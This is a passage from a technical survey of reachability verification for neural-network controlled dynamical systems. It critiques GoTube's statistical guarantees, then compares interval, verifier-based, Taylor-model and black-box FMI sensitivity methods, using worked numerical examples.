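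## GoTube: statistical tubes around neural-network controlled trajectories

DryVR and NeuReach learn bounds that may fail for a small share of initial states. Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues (2022) set out in *GoTube* to cover every state in an initial ball. Their algorithm simulates trajectories from random starts, computes the sensitivity matrix of each, and returns a tube meant to contain all trajectories with a chosen confidence, such as 99 per cent. The tube depends on an estimate of how much the sensitivity varies between the sampled starts. If that estimate is too low, the worst trajectory may lie outside the tube even when the stated confidence is high.

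### From proven to estimated stretching

Many deterministic tools enclose the reachable states in a simple shape, such as a box, and compute the next step from that shape. The shape includes states that no trajectory reaches, and the next step carries them forward. This accumulation of error, known as the wrapping effect, can make the computed tube grow rapidly even when the real trajectories stay close together.

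*Lagrangian Reachability* (Cyranka, Islam and colleagues, 2017) introduced LRT, a tool that bounds how far the flow can stretch a ball of states. LRT encloses the sensitivity matrix in a set that is certain to contain it for every start in a region, and derives from this set the largest factor by which the distance between two trajectories can grow. *Tight Continuous-Time Reachtubes for Lagrangian Reachability* (Cyranka, Islam and colleagues, 2018) extended the tube to the times between steps. *Lagrangian Reachtubes* (Gruenbacher, Cyranka and colleagues, 2020) presented LRT's successor, LRT-NG, which intersects an ordinary ball with an ellipsoid whose shape minimises its volume. These tools give guaranteed bounds, but their errors still build up over long horizons.

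*On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) removed the accumulation by searching separately at each time step for the starting point whose trajectory lies farthest from the centre's. Its method, Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability (SLR), samples random starting points and improves each with a local gradient search. Around each sample it draws a cap, a patch of the ball's surface on which interval arithmetic proves a bound. The guarantee that the caps include the worst starting point is now probabilistic and holds with a chosen confidence.

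The 2020 paper gave theory but no implementation. When Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues wrote one, it took too long to run even on the Dubins car, a simple steering model. GoTube therefore uses a statistical estimate instead of the interval bound inside each cap, and takes more samples instead of running the gradient search. These changes made larger systems feasible, but the bound inside each cap is now also uncertain.

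### How the algorithm builds a tube

The user supplies an initial ball, a list of times, a tightness factor $\mu > 1$ and a permitted failure probability $\gamma$. Like NeuReach, GoTube considers only starting points on the surface of the ball, because one of them leads to the end state farthest from that of the centre. At each time $t$, it proceeds as follows.

1. Simulate from the centre and from random starts on the surface. For each start $x$, record the distance $d(x)$ between its end state and the centre's. Call the largest recorded distance $\bar m$.
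2. Integrate the sensitivity matrix along each trajectory and compute its norm $\lambda_x$, the largest factor by which it lengthens a small displacement.
3. Estimate $\Delta\lambda$, a limit on how fast $\lambda$ changes per unit of distance between starts.
4. Give each sample a cap of radius $r_x$ within which no trajectory should end more than $\mu\bar m$ from the centre's.
5. Use the cap sizes to compute the probability that some cap contains the worst start. If it is too low, draw more samples and repeat.
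6. Return a ball of radius $\mu\bar m$ around the centre's end state.

The cap radius follows from the mean value theorem. If $\Delta\lambda$ is correct, the stretching factor is at most $\lambda_x + \Delta\lambda\,r$ within a distance $r$ of $x$, so the end-state distance there is at most $d(x) + (\lambda_x + \Delta\lambda\,r)\,r$. Setting this equal to $\mu\bar m$ and solving for $r$ gives

$$r_x = \frac{-\lambda_x + \sqrt{\lambda_x^2 + 4\,\Delta\lambda\,(\mu\bar m - d(x))}}{2\,\Delta\lambda}.$$

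In the running example, take an initial ball of radius 0.1 around $(0.2, 0)$, with $\mu = 1.1$ and $t = 1$. The sensitivity matrix is the same for every starting point, so $\lambda_x = 0.798$ and $\Delta\lambda = 0$, and the cap radius reduces to $(\mu\bar m - d(x))/\lambda_x$. A sample in the least contracted direction ends about 0.080 from the centre's trajectory and has a cap of radius 0.01, while a sample in the most contracted direction ends 0.006 away and has a cap of radius 0.10.

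GoTube computes each ball from the initial states rather than from the previous ball, so there is no wrapping effect. Gruenbacher and colleagues report that every time step takes roughly the same time to compute, so the total computing time is roughly proportional to the horizon.

### What the theorem bounds

The published theorem considers $m$ points $x_1,\dots,x_m$ of the initial ball. For enough samples, it promises that

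$$\Pr\Bigl(\mu\bar m \ge \max_{i \le m} d(x_i)\Bigr) \ge 1-\gamma .$$

GoTube bounds the distance from the centre's trajectory at one time. It measures $\bar m$ and $\lambda_x$ at the samples and estimates $\Delta\lambda$. The theorem does not specify how to choose the $m$ points. If they could include the worst starting point, the claim would cover the whole ball, but the proof estimates $\Delta\lambda$ from random pairs of starting points, so it supports only a claim about random points.

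To estimate $\Delta\lambda$, the algorithm draws $m$ random pairs of starts and takes the largest rate at which $\lambda$ changes between the starts in a pair. It repeats this $n$ times, fits an extreme-value distribution (a standard family for maxima) to the $n$ maxima, and lowers the fitted curve by a margin for sampling error. It then chooses $\Delta\lambda$ so that, according to the lowered curve, a new maximum stays below $\Delta\lambda$ with probability $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$.

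The margin shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$, and if it is too large, the lowered curve never rises to $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. Even with a perfect fit, the formula requires at least 105,000 independent maxima for 99 per cent confidence. Gruenbacher and colleagues report a 99 per cent tube for the Dubins car from 20,000 samples, which form at most 10,000 pairs without reusing a start. That run must have either reused samples, which breaks the independence that the proof assumes, or departed from the formula.

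The confidence level also applies to each time step separately. In the code that Gruenbacher and colleagues released, an example command computes a tube for one second in steps of 0.02 seconds, with $\gamma = 0.05$. If each of the 50 balls has a 5 per cent chance of being too small, the theorem allows every run to contain at least one such ball. For 95 per cent confidence in all 50 balls together, a user could set $\gamma = 0.001$ at each step. Even then, the guarantee would not cover the times between steps, and it would rely on a numerical solver with no error bound.

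### Most starts and the worst start

If the caps cover 99.5 per cent of the surface and $\Delta\lambda$ is correct, then at least 99.5 per cent of the starting points on the surface lead into the ball of radius $\mu\bar m$. This does not give 99.5 per cent confidence that the worst starting point leads there too, because the worst starting point is not a random point of the surface.

GoTube's proof doesn't account for this difference. It computes the probability that some cap contains the worst start as $1-\prod_x(1-p_x)$, where $p_x$ is the share of the surface under the cap of sample $x$. The formula would be right if all the caps had the same size, but samples near the worst start have the smallest caps, because their distances $d(x)$ are already close to $\mu\bar m$.

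The error can be large even in a linear loop. Suppose there are 12 state variables, and displacements along one axis keep their length until time $t$ while those along the other axes shrink to almost nothing. The values $\lambda = 1$ and $\Delta\lambda = 0$ are then exact. Most random points on a sphere in 12 dimensions lie nearly at right angles to any given axis, so most sampled trajectories end close to the central trajectory's end state and get large caps. With $\mu = 1.1$, the formula reaches 99.5 per cent after about 1,400 samples. But the ball is large enough only if at least one sample lies within about 25 degrees of the axis, and the chance that any of the samples does is about 2 per cent. The radius is typically 9 per cent too small, although the ball contains the end states of more than 99.99 per cent of the starts on the surface.

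A valid calculation would use the smallest cap's radius for every sample, but that would require trillions of samples in this example. SLR's gradient search would have found the worst starting point from almost any sample.

An underestimate of $\Delta\lambda$ can cause much larger errors. The three-ReLU controller from the DryVR example pushes $x_2$ upwards only when $x_1$ is in a narrow band around 0.3. Suppose the band is a thousand times narrower but has the same peak, and the initial ball has radius 0.5 and centre $(0.5, 0)$. Nothing moves outside the band, so if every sampled point misses it, the sample gives $d = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, and $\lambda$ does not vary. GoTube then returns a ball of radius 0.55 at $t=1$, but the trajectory from $(0.3, 0.458)$ ends 1.47 from the centre. Even with 210,000 random starts, enough for the 105,000 pairs above, there is a 56 per cent probability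 that all of them miss the band.

### What a worst-case claim from samples requires

Random samples can support a claim about every reachable state if a bound on the sensitivity is known in advance. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* assumes a known Lipschitz constant, an initial set without thin spikes and a sampling density that is nowhere too low. It calculates how many samples ensure that every reachable state lies within distance $r$ of a sampled end state.

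For the ball of radius 0.1 in the running example, with $r = 0.01$ and 99 per cent confidence, the Lipschitz constant of 3.70 requires about 54 million simulations at $t=1$. The true growth factor of 0.80 would require only about 13,000. An engineer who knows such a bound could also cover the initial ball with a regular grid, as C2E2 does, and be certain of the conclusion.

The paper also proves a lower limit on the number of samples needed by any method that reconstructs the reachable set from random end states alone. With the same numbers, such a method needs at least 80,000 samples for the worst system with that Lipschitz constant, and more than 100 trillion if there are six state variables. These limits don't apply directly to GoTube, which also uses sensitivity matrices and only has to bound the set's radius.

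The effect of dimension also appears in the paper's experiments on a simulated robot arm with a conventional tracking controller. With uniform sampling, the fitted trend implies that halving the error takes about 12 times as many samples for four state variables and 65 times as many for eight. These factors fell to about 7 and 23 when an algorithm chose starting points to target uncovered regions.

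### Experiments on neural-network controllers

Gruenbacher and colleagues tested GoTube on two networks that balance a pole on a moving cart. One is a continuous-time recurrent network (CT-RNN), whose neurons follow their own differential equations. The other is a liquid time-constant network (LTC), a variant in which how fast the neurons respond depends on the input. The state of the closed loop therefore includes the neurons' activations as well as the motion of the cart and pole. The paper describes another CT-RNN, with 16 neurons, as twice the size of earlier benchmarks. This implies that the cart-pole CT-RNN has eight neurons and that its closed loop has 12 state variables.

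The table gives average tube volumes at 95 per cent confidence with $\mu = 1.1$. The deterministic tools LRT, CAPD and Flow* failed in all four cases.

| Cart-pole controller | Horizon | LRT-NG | GoTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT-RNN | 1 s | $3.9\times10^{-27}$ | $8.8\times10^{-34}$ |
| CT-RNN | 10 s | failed | $1.1\times10^{-19}$ |
| LTC | 0.35 s | $4.5\times10^{-33}$ | $4.9\times10^{-37}$ |
| LTC | 10 s | failed | $8.7\times10^{-21}$ |

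Comparing tubes by volume exaggerates their differences in high dimensions. For the CT-RNN at one second, LRT-NG's tube has over four million times the volume of GoTube's, but in 12 dimensions this corresponds to a radius only about 3.6 times as large. LRT-NG's tube is also a proven enclosure, while GoTube's is statistical.

The confidence level has little effect on the size of GoTube's tubes. For the CT-RNN at one second, the volume was $9.9\times10^{-34}$ at 90 per cent, $8.8\times10^{-34}$ at 95 per cent and $1.2\times10^{-33}$ at 99 per cent. A higher level only makes the algorithm draw more samples, which may slightly raise the largest observed distance. A user therefore can't infer the confidence level from the size of the tube.

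At 99 per cent confidence, GoTube had the smallest or joint smallest volume on three of five classical systems without neural networks. LRT-NG did better on the other two, a robot arm and a heart-cell model, but when the robot arm's initial ball was ten times as wide, GoTube's volume was less than 0.5 per cent of LRT-NG's. On the Dubins car, the deterministic tubes grew explosively after about 20 seconds, while GoTube's stayed narrow for 40 seconds. GoTube's tube took an hour to compute on a workstation with one graphics processor.

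Gruenbacher and colleagues also ran GoTube on three CT-RNN models that the other tools could not handle. Two were controllers, one for an unstable linear system and one for a pendulum, both with a horizon of ten seconds. The third was the 16-neuron network, which had learned to oscillate and was not a controller. Lower values of $\mu$ gave smaller tubes but took longer, up to roughly 400 minutes for the linear system. The smallest volume for the 16-neuron model is $2.1\times10^{-3}$ in the text but $2.1\times10^{-38}$ in a figure caption. In 16 dimensions, these correspond to radii of about 0.7 and 0.005.

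The experiments compare tube volumes, horizons and running times, but they do not report how often a tube missed a trajectory. Fresh random simulations would test whether a tube contains most trajectories, but a gradient search for the farthest trajectory would be a better test of the worst-case claim.

### Later work

*Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022) describes SLR and GoTube as the closest earlier work on verifying neural ODEs, but classes both as limited to purely continuous-time models. The GoTube paper lists random disturbances as another limitation and acknowledges that the computation required grows exponentially with dimension.

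*TubeDAgger* (2025) uses GoTube to bound the states that a learned expert policy visits, aiming to reduce how often an expert has to intervene. It describes GoTube as adding samples until the caps' total coverage of the surface reaches the desired confidence level. This again equates covering most starting points with confidence about the worst one.

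## Interval methods: bounding sensitivity through the controller network

Interval methods put a lower and an upper bound on every entry of the sensitivity matrix, valid for every initial state in a box, whereas GoTube estimates how much the sensitivity varies from random initial states. If the bounds are proven, the claim about the reachable states is proven too. Proving bounds tight enough to be useful is hard when the control loop contains a neural network.

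### From sensitivity bounds to a box

*Sampled-data reachability analysis using sensitivity and mixed-monotonicity*, by Meyer, Coogan and Arcak, builds on the case where no entry of the sensitivity matrix changes sign as the initial state varies over a box. Each component of the final state then either never decreases or never increases with each component of the initial state. A map with this property is called mixed-monotone. The minimum and maximum of each final component therefore occur at opposite corners of the box, and simulating from those corners gives the smallest box that contains the reachable set. This takes at most $2n$ simulations for $n$ state variables.

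Suppose the running example starts with position between 0.1 and 0.3 and velocity between $-0.1$ and 0.1. The first row of $S(1)$ is positive, so the final position is largest from the corner $(0.3, 0.1)$ and smallest from $(0.1, -0.1)$. The second row is negative, so the final velocity is smallest from the first corner and largest from the second. Simulating from these two corners gives bounds at $t=1$ of 0.037 to 0.203 for position and $-0.149$ to $-0.037$ for velocity. The resulting box has about nine times the area of the reachable set, which is a thin, slanted parallelogram.

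Now let the initial position vary from 0.2 to 3.2. The controller stays saturated for the whole second when the initial position is 3.2 and is never saturated when it is 0.2. In between, it starts saturated and leaves saturation during the second. The entry $S_{22}$, the effect of initial velocity on final velocity, then ranges from $-0.153$ to 1, so its sign is no longer fixed.

Meyer and colleagues handle this case by adding a correction. If one adds 0.153 times the initial velocity to the final velocity, the sum never decreases with the initial velocity, and its extremes are again at corners. Removing the added term afterwards widens the result by at most $0.153 \times 0.2 = 0.031$ at each end. In general, let $w_j$ be the width of the initial box along axis $j$, and let $e_{ij}$ be how far the interval for $S_{ij}$ extends past zero on its shorter side. Then

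$$\xi_i(\ell^i,t) - \sum_j e_{ij}w_j \;\le\; \xi_i(x_0,t) \;\le\; \xi_i(h^i,t) + \sum_j e_{ij}w_j ,$$

where the corners $\ell^i$ and $h^i$ are chosen as if each $S_{ij}$ had the sign of its interval's midpoint.

For the final velocity, the two corners are $(3.2, -0.1)$ and $(0.2, 0.1)$, which end at $-1.1$ and $-0.103$. The correction widens this range to $-1.131$ to $-0.072$. The true range is $-1.1$ to $-0.083$, so the uncorrected range would have excluded the final velocity from $(0.2, -0.1)$, which is $-0.083$.

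### Bounds from sampling and falsification

The theorem holds for any valid sensitivity bounds, and Meyer and colleagues offer two ways to find them. The first bounds the Jacobian over all states the system can visit, then uses interval arithmetic to enclose the solutions of $\dot S = JS$. The resulting bounds are guaranteed to hold but are often loose. The second estimates the sensitivity's range from sampled initial states and a local search, without guaranteeing that the bounds hold.

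On a traffic model with three road links, the sampled bounds gave a box 1.7 times the volume of the reachable set, compared with 5.1 times for interval arithmetic. With 11 links, the interval box was 68 times the volume of the sampled one but took under a second to compute, while sampling and searching took almost 15 minutes. For a satellite over 92 minutes, interval arithmetic would have needed a series of 88,883 terms, so only the sampled bounds were practical.

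Sampled bounds can miss a narrow spike in the controller's output, as the three-ReLU controller from the DryVR section shows. Its sensitivity matrix is the identity at every start outside the spike around $x_1 = 0.3$, so samples that miss the spike all give the same matrix, and a gradient-based local search has no direction to follow. The method then returns the segment $x_2 = 0$, although the trajectory from $(0.3,0)$ reaches $x_2 = 1$.

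Such failures also occur in smooth systems. In *Interval Reachability Analysis using Second-Order Sensitivity*, Meyer and Arcak tested the procedure on a unicycle model with six state variables. After 64 samples and two rounds of searching, the estimated range still excluded some sensitivities that occurred at random initial states.

### Second-order sensitivity

Meyer and Arcak restore certainty by bounding how fast the sensitivity can change between samples. Their algorithm has four steps.

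1. Use interval arithmetic and bounds on the Jacobian to enclose the sensitivity matrix at all times up to $t$.
2. Use this enclosure, with bounds on the second derivatives of the dynamics, to enclose the second derivatives of the end state with respect to the start.
3. Compute the sensitivity at sampled starts and widen the observed range of each entry $S_{ij}$ by
$$d\,\sum_k \max\left|\frac{\partial^2 \xi_i}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_k}\right| ,$$
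where $d$ is the largest distance, in any coordinate, from a start in the box to its nearest sample.
4. Apply the box theorem to the widened ranges.

The system $\dot x = -x^3$, for which Donzé and Maler's estimate produced a false proof, is a good test. For starts between 0 and 2 and $t = 1$, the exact formula for the trajectories shows that the sensitivity changes by at most 1.214 per unit of distance between starts. One sample at the centre gives a sensitivity of $0.19 \pm 1.21$, a range too wide to show whether it is positive. With 32 evenly spaced samples, every start is within 0.031 of a sample, and the widened range is entirely positive. The end states must therefore lie between 0 and 0.667, the end states from 0 and 2. This range includes the stationary trajectory from 0, which the false proof left out.

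On the unicycle, computing Meyer and Arcak's bounds took 2 seconds in total with one sample, 5 with 64 and 38 with 729. The single-sample bounds were about as loose as those from plain interval arithmetic, and the other two were tighter. The 729 samples are only three per axis in six dimensions, so tighter bounds require much more computation as the dimension grows.

The proof requires twice differentiable dynamics, which excludes ReLU controllers. In the spike example, the sensitivity of $x_2$ to $x_1$ jumps from 0 to 500 at one kink and from 500 to $-500$ at the next. No finite bound on the second derivative holds across a kink, so the sensitivity sampled on one side does not bound the sensitivity on the other.

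### Bounding the slopes of a ReLU network

The box theorem still holds despite the kinks. The end state is a Lipschitz function of the start, so the sensitivity matrix exists at almost every start. If an entry of the matrix is never negative wherever the matrix exists, the corresponding component of the end state cannot decrease as the corresponding component of the start increases. Valid bounds therefore have to cover the slopes on both sides of every kink that a trajectory can reach.

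One way to obtain them is to use the C2E2 section's averaged Jacobian, which governs the difference $y$ between two trajectories. A ReLU contributes an average slope between 0 and 1, however many times the line between the two states crosses its kink. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese, 2025) requires the slope of every activation function to stay within the same limits, which leaky ReLU, sigmoid and tanh units also satisfy.

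For the clipped controller, this gives

$$\dot y = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -2s(t) & -3s(t)\end{pmatrix} y, \qquad 0 \le s(t) \le 1 .$$

The table gives the range of each entry of $S(1)$ over all possible functions $s(t)$, and the true range for initial positions between 0.2 and 3.2.

| Entry | Range for any slope from 0 to 1 | True range |
|---|---|---|
| $S_{11}$ | 0.597 to 1 | 0.600 to 1 |
| $S_{12}$ | 0.233 to 1 | 0.233 to 1 |
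| $S_{21}$ | −0.5 to 0 | −0.5 to 0 |
| $S_{22}$ | −0.153 to 1 | −0.153 to 1 |

The bounds are almost exact because the calculation uses the same slope $s$ in both entries of the bottom row. Interval arithmetic treats the two entries as independent, which lowers the bound on $S_{21}$ from $-0.5$ to $-1.40$.

A second loss of precision occurs inside the network. The controller computes $\mathrm{sat}(z)$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(z+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z-1) - 1$, so its slope is the difference between the slopes of two units. This difference is never negative, because the second unit is active only when the first one is. If an analysis lets each slope vary independently between 0 and 1, however, the difference can be anything from $-1$ to 1. The analysis then includes controllers that push the mass away from the origin, and the upper bound on $S_{22}$ rises from 1 to about 30. If the analysis can first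 show that $z$ stays above $-1$, the first unit's slope is exactly 1 and the difference is again between 0 and 1.

### How network verifiers bound outputs and slopes

Network verifiers avoid some of these losses by using linear functions of the input as bounds, which keep track of how the units depend on it. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* explains the method. Suppose that a ReLU's input $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l \ge 0$ the unit is the identity, and if $u \le 0$ it is zero. In between, the verifier encloses it by two lines:

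$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

The verifier first writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's units. For a lower bound, it replaces each unit with a positive weight by its lower line and each unit with a negative weight by its upper line. It then substitutes the previous layer's formula and repeats both steps until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear function of the input that lies below the output everywhere in the box. Reversing the choice of lines gives an upper bound.

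For the clipped controller with $z$ between 0 and 2, the first unit is always active, so $\mathrm{sat}(z) = z - \mathrm{ReLU}(z-1)$. The upper line for the remaining unit is $z/2$, which gives $\mathrm{sat}(z) \ge z/2$. The lower line, with slope $\alpha$, gives $\mathrm{sat}(z) \le z$ for $\alpha=0$ and $\mathrm{sat}(z) \le 1$ for $\alpha=1$. At $z=1$ the lower bound is 0.5, but the true value is 1. Splitting the interval at $z=1$ makes the bounds exact on both halves.

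Alpha-beta-CROWN automates such splits. When a bound is too loose to decide a property, it divides the input box and bounds each part separately, processing tens of thousands of parts in parallel on a graphics processor. One of its rules splits the axis $i$ with the largest $|a_i|w_i$, where $a_i$ is the linear bound's coefficient for that axis and $w_i$ is the box's width along it. It also searches for counterexamples before and during splitting, and returns an inconclusive answer if it runs out of time.

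To bound slopes, the verifier takes the list of operations that computes the network, adds the chain-rule operations that compute its derivative, and applies the same procedure to the longer list. This gives certified bounds on the controller's Jacobian, which an interval method can insert into the sensitivity equation.

### Why separate bounds inflate the box

A simple way to combine a verifier with a plant model is to compute the range of controller outputs over the current box and assume the plant can receive any input in that range. This loses the link between state and input, so the analysis has to include cases that cannot occur, such as a fast-moving mass receiving the push that the controller would give only to a slow one.

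Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan developed interval methods that preserve this link, and Ajeyemi and colleagues build on their framework. The verifier supplies linear bounds $Cx + \underline d \le g(x) \le Cx + \overline d$, and the method inserts them into the plant's equations before it bounds anything else. It then tracks both ends of each state variable's interval with an embedding system, a differential equation in $2n$ variables. One trajectory of this system gives a box at every time. To find how fast the box's upper velocity face must move, for example, the method considers only states on that face, because a trajectory can exceed the upper velocity bound only by crossing it.

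The difference is large even for the running example without clipping. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the box's widths in position and velocity. With separate bounds, the controller's output range has width $2w_1+3w_2$, so

$$\dot w_1 = w_2, \qquad \dot w_2 = 2w_1 + 3w_2 .$$

When the dynamics include the controller, the braking force at each velocity face depends on that face's own velocity, and the second equation becomes $\dot w_2 = 2w_1 - 3w_2$. The table compares the widths at $t=1$ for a square that starts 0.2 wide.

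| Method | Width in position | Width in velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds on controller and plant | 2.74 | 9.46 |
| Controller bounds inside the dynamics | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Exact sensitivity matrix | 0.167 | 0.112 |

The remaining gap between the last two rows comes from the wrapping effect. The embedding system keeps only a box at each moment, so it loses the information that the masses furthest to the right are also moving left fastest. The sensitivity matrix relates the end state directly to the start, without intermediate boxes.

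The alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial also treats the plant and controller as a single function. For discrete-time loops, it bounds the map from one state to the next over a box and uses the result as the next input box. This keeps the link between state and control input within each step, but passing on a box can lose correlations between steps.

### Carrying dependencies across steps

A Taylor model keeps these correlations. It represents the state as a polynomial in the coordinates of the initial box, plus an interval that contains everything the polynomial leaves out. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) mostly uses the simplest form, $c + Az + I$. Here $z$ is a point of the initial box in scaled coordinates, with time as an extra variable, $A$ serves as a sensitivity matrix, and $I$ is the interval.

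The tool DiffReach assumes that the controller reads the state at regular times and holds its output until the next reading. At each reading, a verifier bounds the output above and below by two linear functions with the same slope. This pair is a linear Taylor model, so the tool can pass it to the plant's equations without converting it to a box. Earlier tools that combined Taylor models with network verifiers typically made that conversion and lost the correlations between the state and the controller's output.

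Shen and Chou ran the method on a graphics processor to test how it scales. For six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables, it computed sets over 100 steps, or two seconds, in 0.20 seconds. In the position coordinates, these sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 simulations. The bounds were looser for a ten-joint arm with 40 state variables. Over one second, the computed range of the arm's tip was 0.84 by 1.23, against a sampled range of 0.48 by 0.63. Dividing the initial box into 512 parts reduced the computed range to 0.74 by 0.90 and raised the computing time from 0.05 to 0.39 seconds.

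Their tests of trained neural controllers use smaller systems, including a single quadrotor. When they extended its horizon fivefold, 42 per cent of the continuous-time tubes became infinitely large. Splitting the initial box along the three rotation angles cut this to 24 per cent and, among the finite tubes, reduced the median volume from 18.6 to 6.2 times the sampled volume. DiffReach can differentiate a tube's size with respect to the network's weights, so Shen and Chou also trained controllers to have small tubes, though this made tracking slightly worse.

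Taylor polynomials have their own limit when the controller uses smooth activations, as Xie and Alanwar (2026) explain in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*. A Taylor series converges only up to the nearest point in the complex plane where the function becomes infinite. For a sigmoid $\sigma(x/\tau)$ expanded at its switching point, the nearest such point is $\pi\tau$ away. With $\tau=0.25$, no Taylor polynomial, whatever its degree, can accurately cover an interval that extends more than 0.79 to either side. Xie and Alanwar instead use a Chebyshev polynomial fitted to the whole interval.

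For loops with neural controllers, the gain from using Chebyshev instead of Taylor polynomials depended on the system. On TORA, a mechanical oscillator, the largest initial set that the method could certify was 1.25 to 1.67 times as wide with Chebyshev as with Taylor polynomials of degree four. On adaptive cruise control it was only 1.05 times as wide. The improvement was clearest on two systems without a network, where the Taylor version lost its bounds after 17 steps on one and 21 on the other, while the Chebyshev version proved the safety requirement over all 100 steps. Both versions analyse the formula a numerical solver uses to advance the state. A proof for the differential equation would also need a bound on the solver's error and another for the times between steps.

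### Certified backward reachability

NeuralExplorer's learned inverse sensitivity gives one start for each end state, but a loop with a sampled controller may send many starts to the same end state, so the inverse can be a set. Suppose the running example's controller reads the state every 0.382 seconds and holds the force constant in between. The starts $(0.2, 0)$ and $(0.181, 0.1)$ then both arrive at $(0.171, -0.153)$ after one period, as do all unsaturated starts on the line through them.

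The backward reachable set of a target contains every initial state that leads to the target. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) computes an inner and an outer approximation of this set. Every state in the inner approximation leads to the target. No state outside the outer approximation does, so any initial set that does not overlap the outer approximation provably avoids the target. States in the outer approximation but not the inner one remain undecided.

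BernBRS divides a box of inputs into parts and computes linear lower and upper bounds on the network's output for each. It accepts a part if the bounds place all its outputs in the target and discards it if they place all of them outside. For an undecided part, it works backward from the target through the layers to rule out some inputs, then splits the rest where the estimated improvement is largest. The method requires activations that are Bernstein polynomials, the type that RampoNN uses for its plant models. A designer with a ReLU controller would have to retrain it or use another tool.

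Albool and Shoukry applied BernBRS to HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state variables and a controller with 128 hidden units. They replaced the simulator's steps with linear approximations along a recorded run and merged these with the controller into a single network. The target was a forward tilt of at least one radian, which means the robot is falling. For five recorded falls, they computed which states lead to the target up to 20 steps, or one second, later. The certificates cover only the linearised model, which may differ from the simulator when a foot touches or leaves the ground.

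In tests on image classifiers, the inner set contained on average between 2 and 85 per cent of the true set, so a large part can remain undecided. The lowest shares were on some of the widest networks. The networks had up to 2.3 million parameters, and no run took more than 176 seconds. A competing method based on linear bounds certified no inner set in the same time.

### The controller that is actually deployed

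All these proofs concern a network with fixed, known weights. If an engineer retrains the network after verification or rounds its weights to fit a smaller processor, the deployed controller differs from the one verified. Ajeyemi and colleagues deal with one such mismatch. Their real controller solves an optimisation problem at every moment, but they verify a network that imitates it. A second theorem bounds the distance between the two systems' trajectories, and they enlarge the verified box by that bound.

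The same approach works for arithmetic. The theorems assume exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds after every operation. Suppose that rounding changes the running example's force by at most $\varepsilon$ and that the controller stays unsaturated. The position at $t=1$ then shifts by at most

$$\varepsilon\int_0^1 \bigl(e^{-\tau}-e^{-2\tau}\bigr)\,d\tau \approx 0.20\,\varepsilon .$$

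If the force can take only 256 evenly spaced values between $-1$ and 1, $\varepsilon$ is 0.004 and the shift is at most 0.0008. The standard 32-bit format has a relative rounding error of about $6\times10^{-8}$ per operation, so its effect is usually far smaller, though the errors accumulate in a large network. The verifier's arithmetic also has rounding errors. If it doesn't round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, it can return a bound that is slightly too tight, which could invalidate a proof with almost no margin.

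Measurement errors are often larger. Writing the controller as $u = g(x)$ assumes that it receives the exact state, but a real controller receives sensor readings or an estimate. In the running example, an error of 0.01 in the measured state can change the force by 0.036 and the position at $t=1$ by 0.007. If the sensors don't measure velocity, the controller needs an estimator. The estimator's internal variables become part of the closed loop's state and add to the dimension of the initial set.

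The sampling period affects sensitivity and can make a stable loop unstable. If the running example's controller updates every 0.1 seconds instead of continuously, the effect of initial velocity on position at $t=1$ falls from 0.233 to 0.199. The loop remains stable for any period below two thirds of a second. At 0.7 seconds, small deviations from the origin change sign and grow by 13 per cent with each update, although the mass provably settles there in the continuous-time model of the same controller. DiffReach includes the sampling period in its model. The embedding system of Ajeyemi and colleagues assumes a controller that reacts continuously, so its boxes do not cover a sampled implementation unless someone also bounds the effect of the delay.

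## Black-box simulation models: what an estimated sensitivity leaves unproved

Interval methods need the plant's equations and the network's weights. An engineer who buys a component model from a supplier may get only a program that runs the simulation. In *Reachability analysis of FMI models using data-driven dynamic sensitivity*, Bogomolov, Gomes and colleagues (2024) compute reachable sets for such programs. They intend the method for digital twins, which are simulations that run alongside a working machine and predict what it will do.

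### What the standard exposes

The models follow the Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI), which more than 280 tools support, according to the Modelica Association's *The leading standard to exchange dynamic simulation models*. A packaged model, or functional mock-up unit, is a ZIP file that contains a description of the model's variables and the model itself, as compiled code, source code or both. In Model Exchange, one type of the interface, the unit returns the state's rate of change and the engineer's solver advances time. In Co-Simulation, another type, the unit contains its own solver and advances by a requested time step.

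Bogomolov and colleagues need functions that set an input, read an output and advance the time. Their sensitivity method also needs a function that returns the partial derivative of one variable with respect to another. The standard makes this function optional, so some units lack it.

Choosing the initial state can also be difficult. The Modelica Association (2022) notes that, depending on the interface type, an engineer can directly access only part of a unit's internal state, which may include items such as delay buffers. Two runs from the same visible start can then differ. Some units can save their complete state and restore it later, so an engineer can return to an earlier state but cannot learn from this alone how to shift the hidden part.

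### Building the sensitivity equation from calls

A plant model often consists of several connected units, and derivatives are available only for each unit separately. Bogomolov and colleagues combine them with the chain rule. They list every path along which one variable influences another, multiply the partial derivatives along each path, and add the products.

Their example has two masses joined by a spring and a damper, with one unit per mass. The position of the first mass affects its acceleration directly, through a spring of stiffness $c_1$ that ties it to a wall. It also affects the second unit, which computes the force in the coupling spring, of stiffness $c_c$, and sends it back. With mass $m_1$, the two paths give

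$$\frac{d\dot v_1}{dx_1} = -\frac{c_1}{m_1} - \frac{c_c}{m_1}.$$

If a neural-network controller had its own unit, the second path would run through the network, and that unit would have to supply the network's derivative.

Repeating this for every pair of state variables gives the Jacobian $J$. The method then uses Euler's method to update the sensitivity matrix $S$, replacing it with $S + HJS$ after each time step of length $H$. In the running example, 100 steps of 0.01 seconds give 0.5994 for the effect of initial position on position at $t=1$, slightly below the true 0.6004. The error shrinks with the step size, but the method does not bound it, and an underestimate could make a computed set too small.

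### Two ways to compute a reachable set

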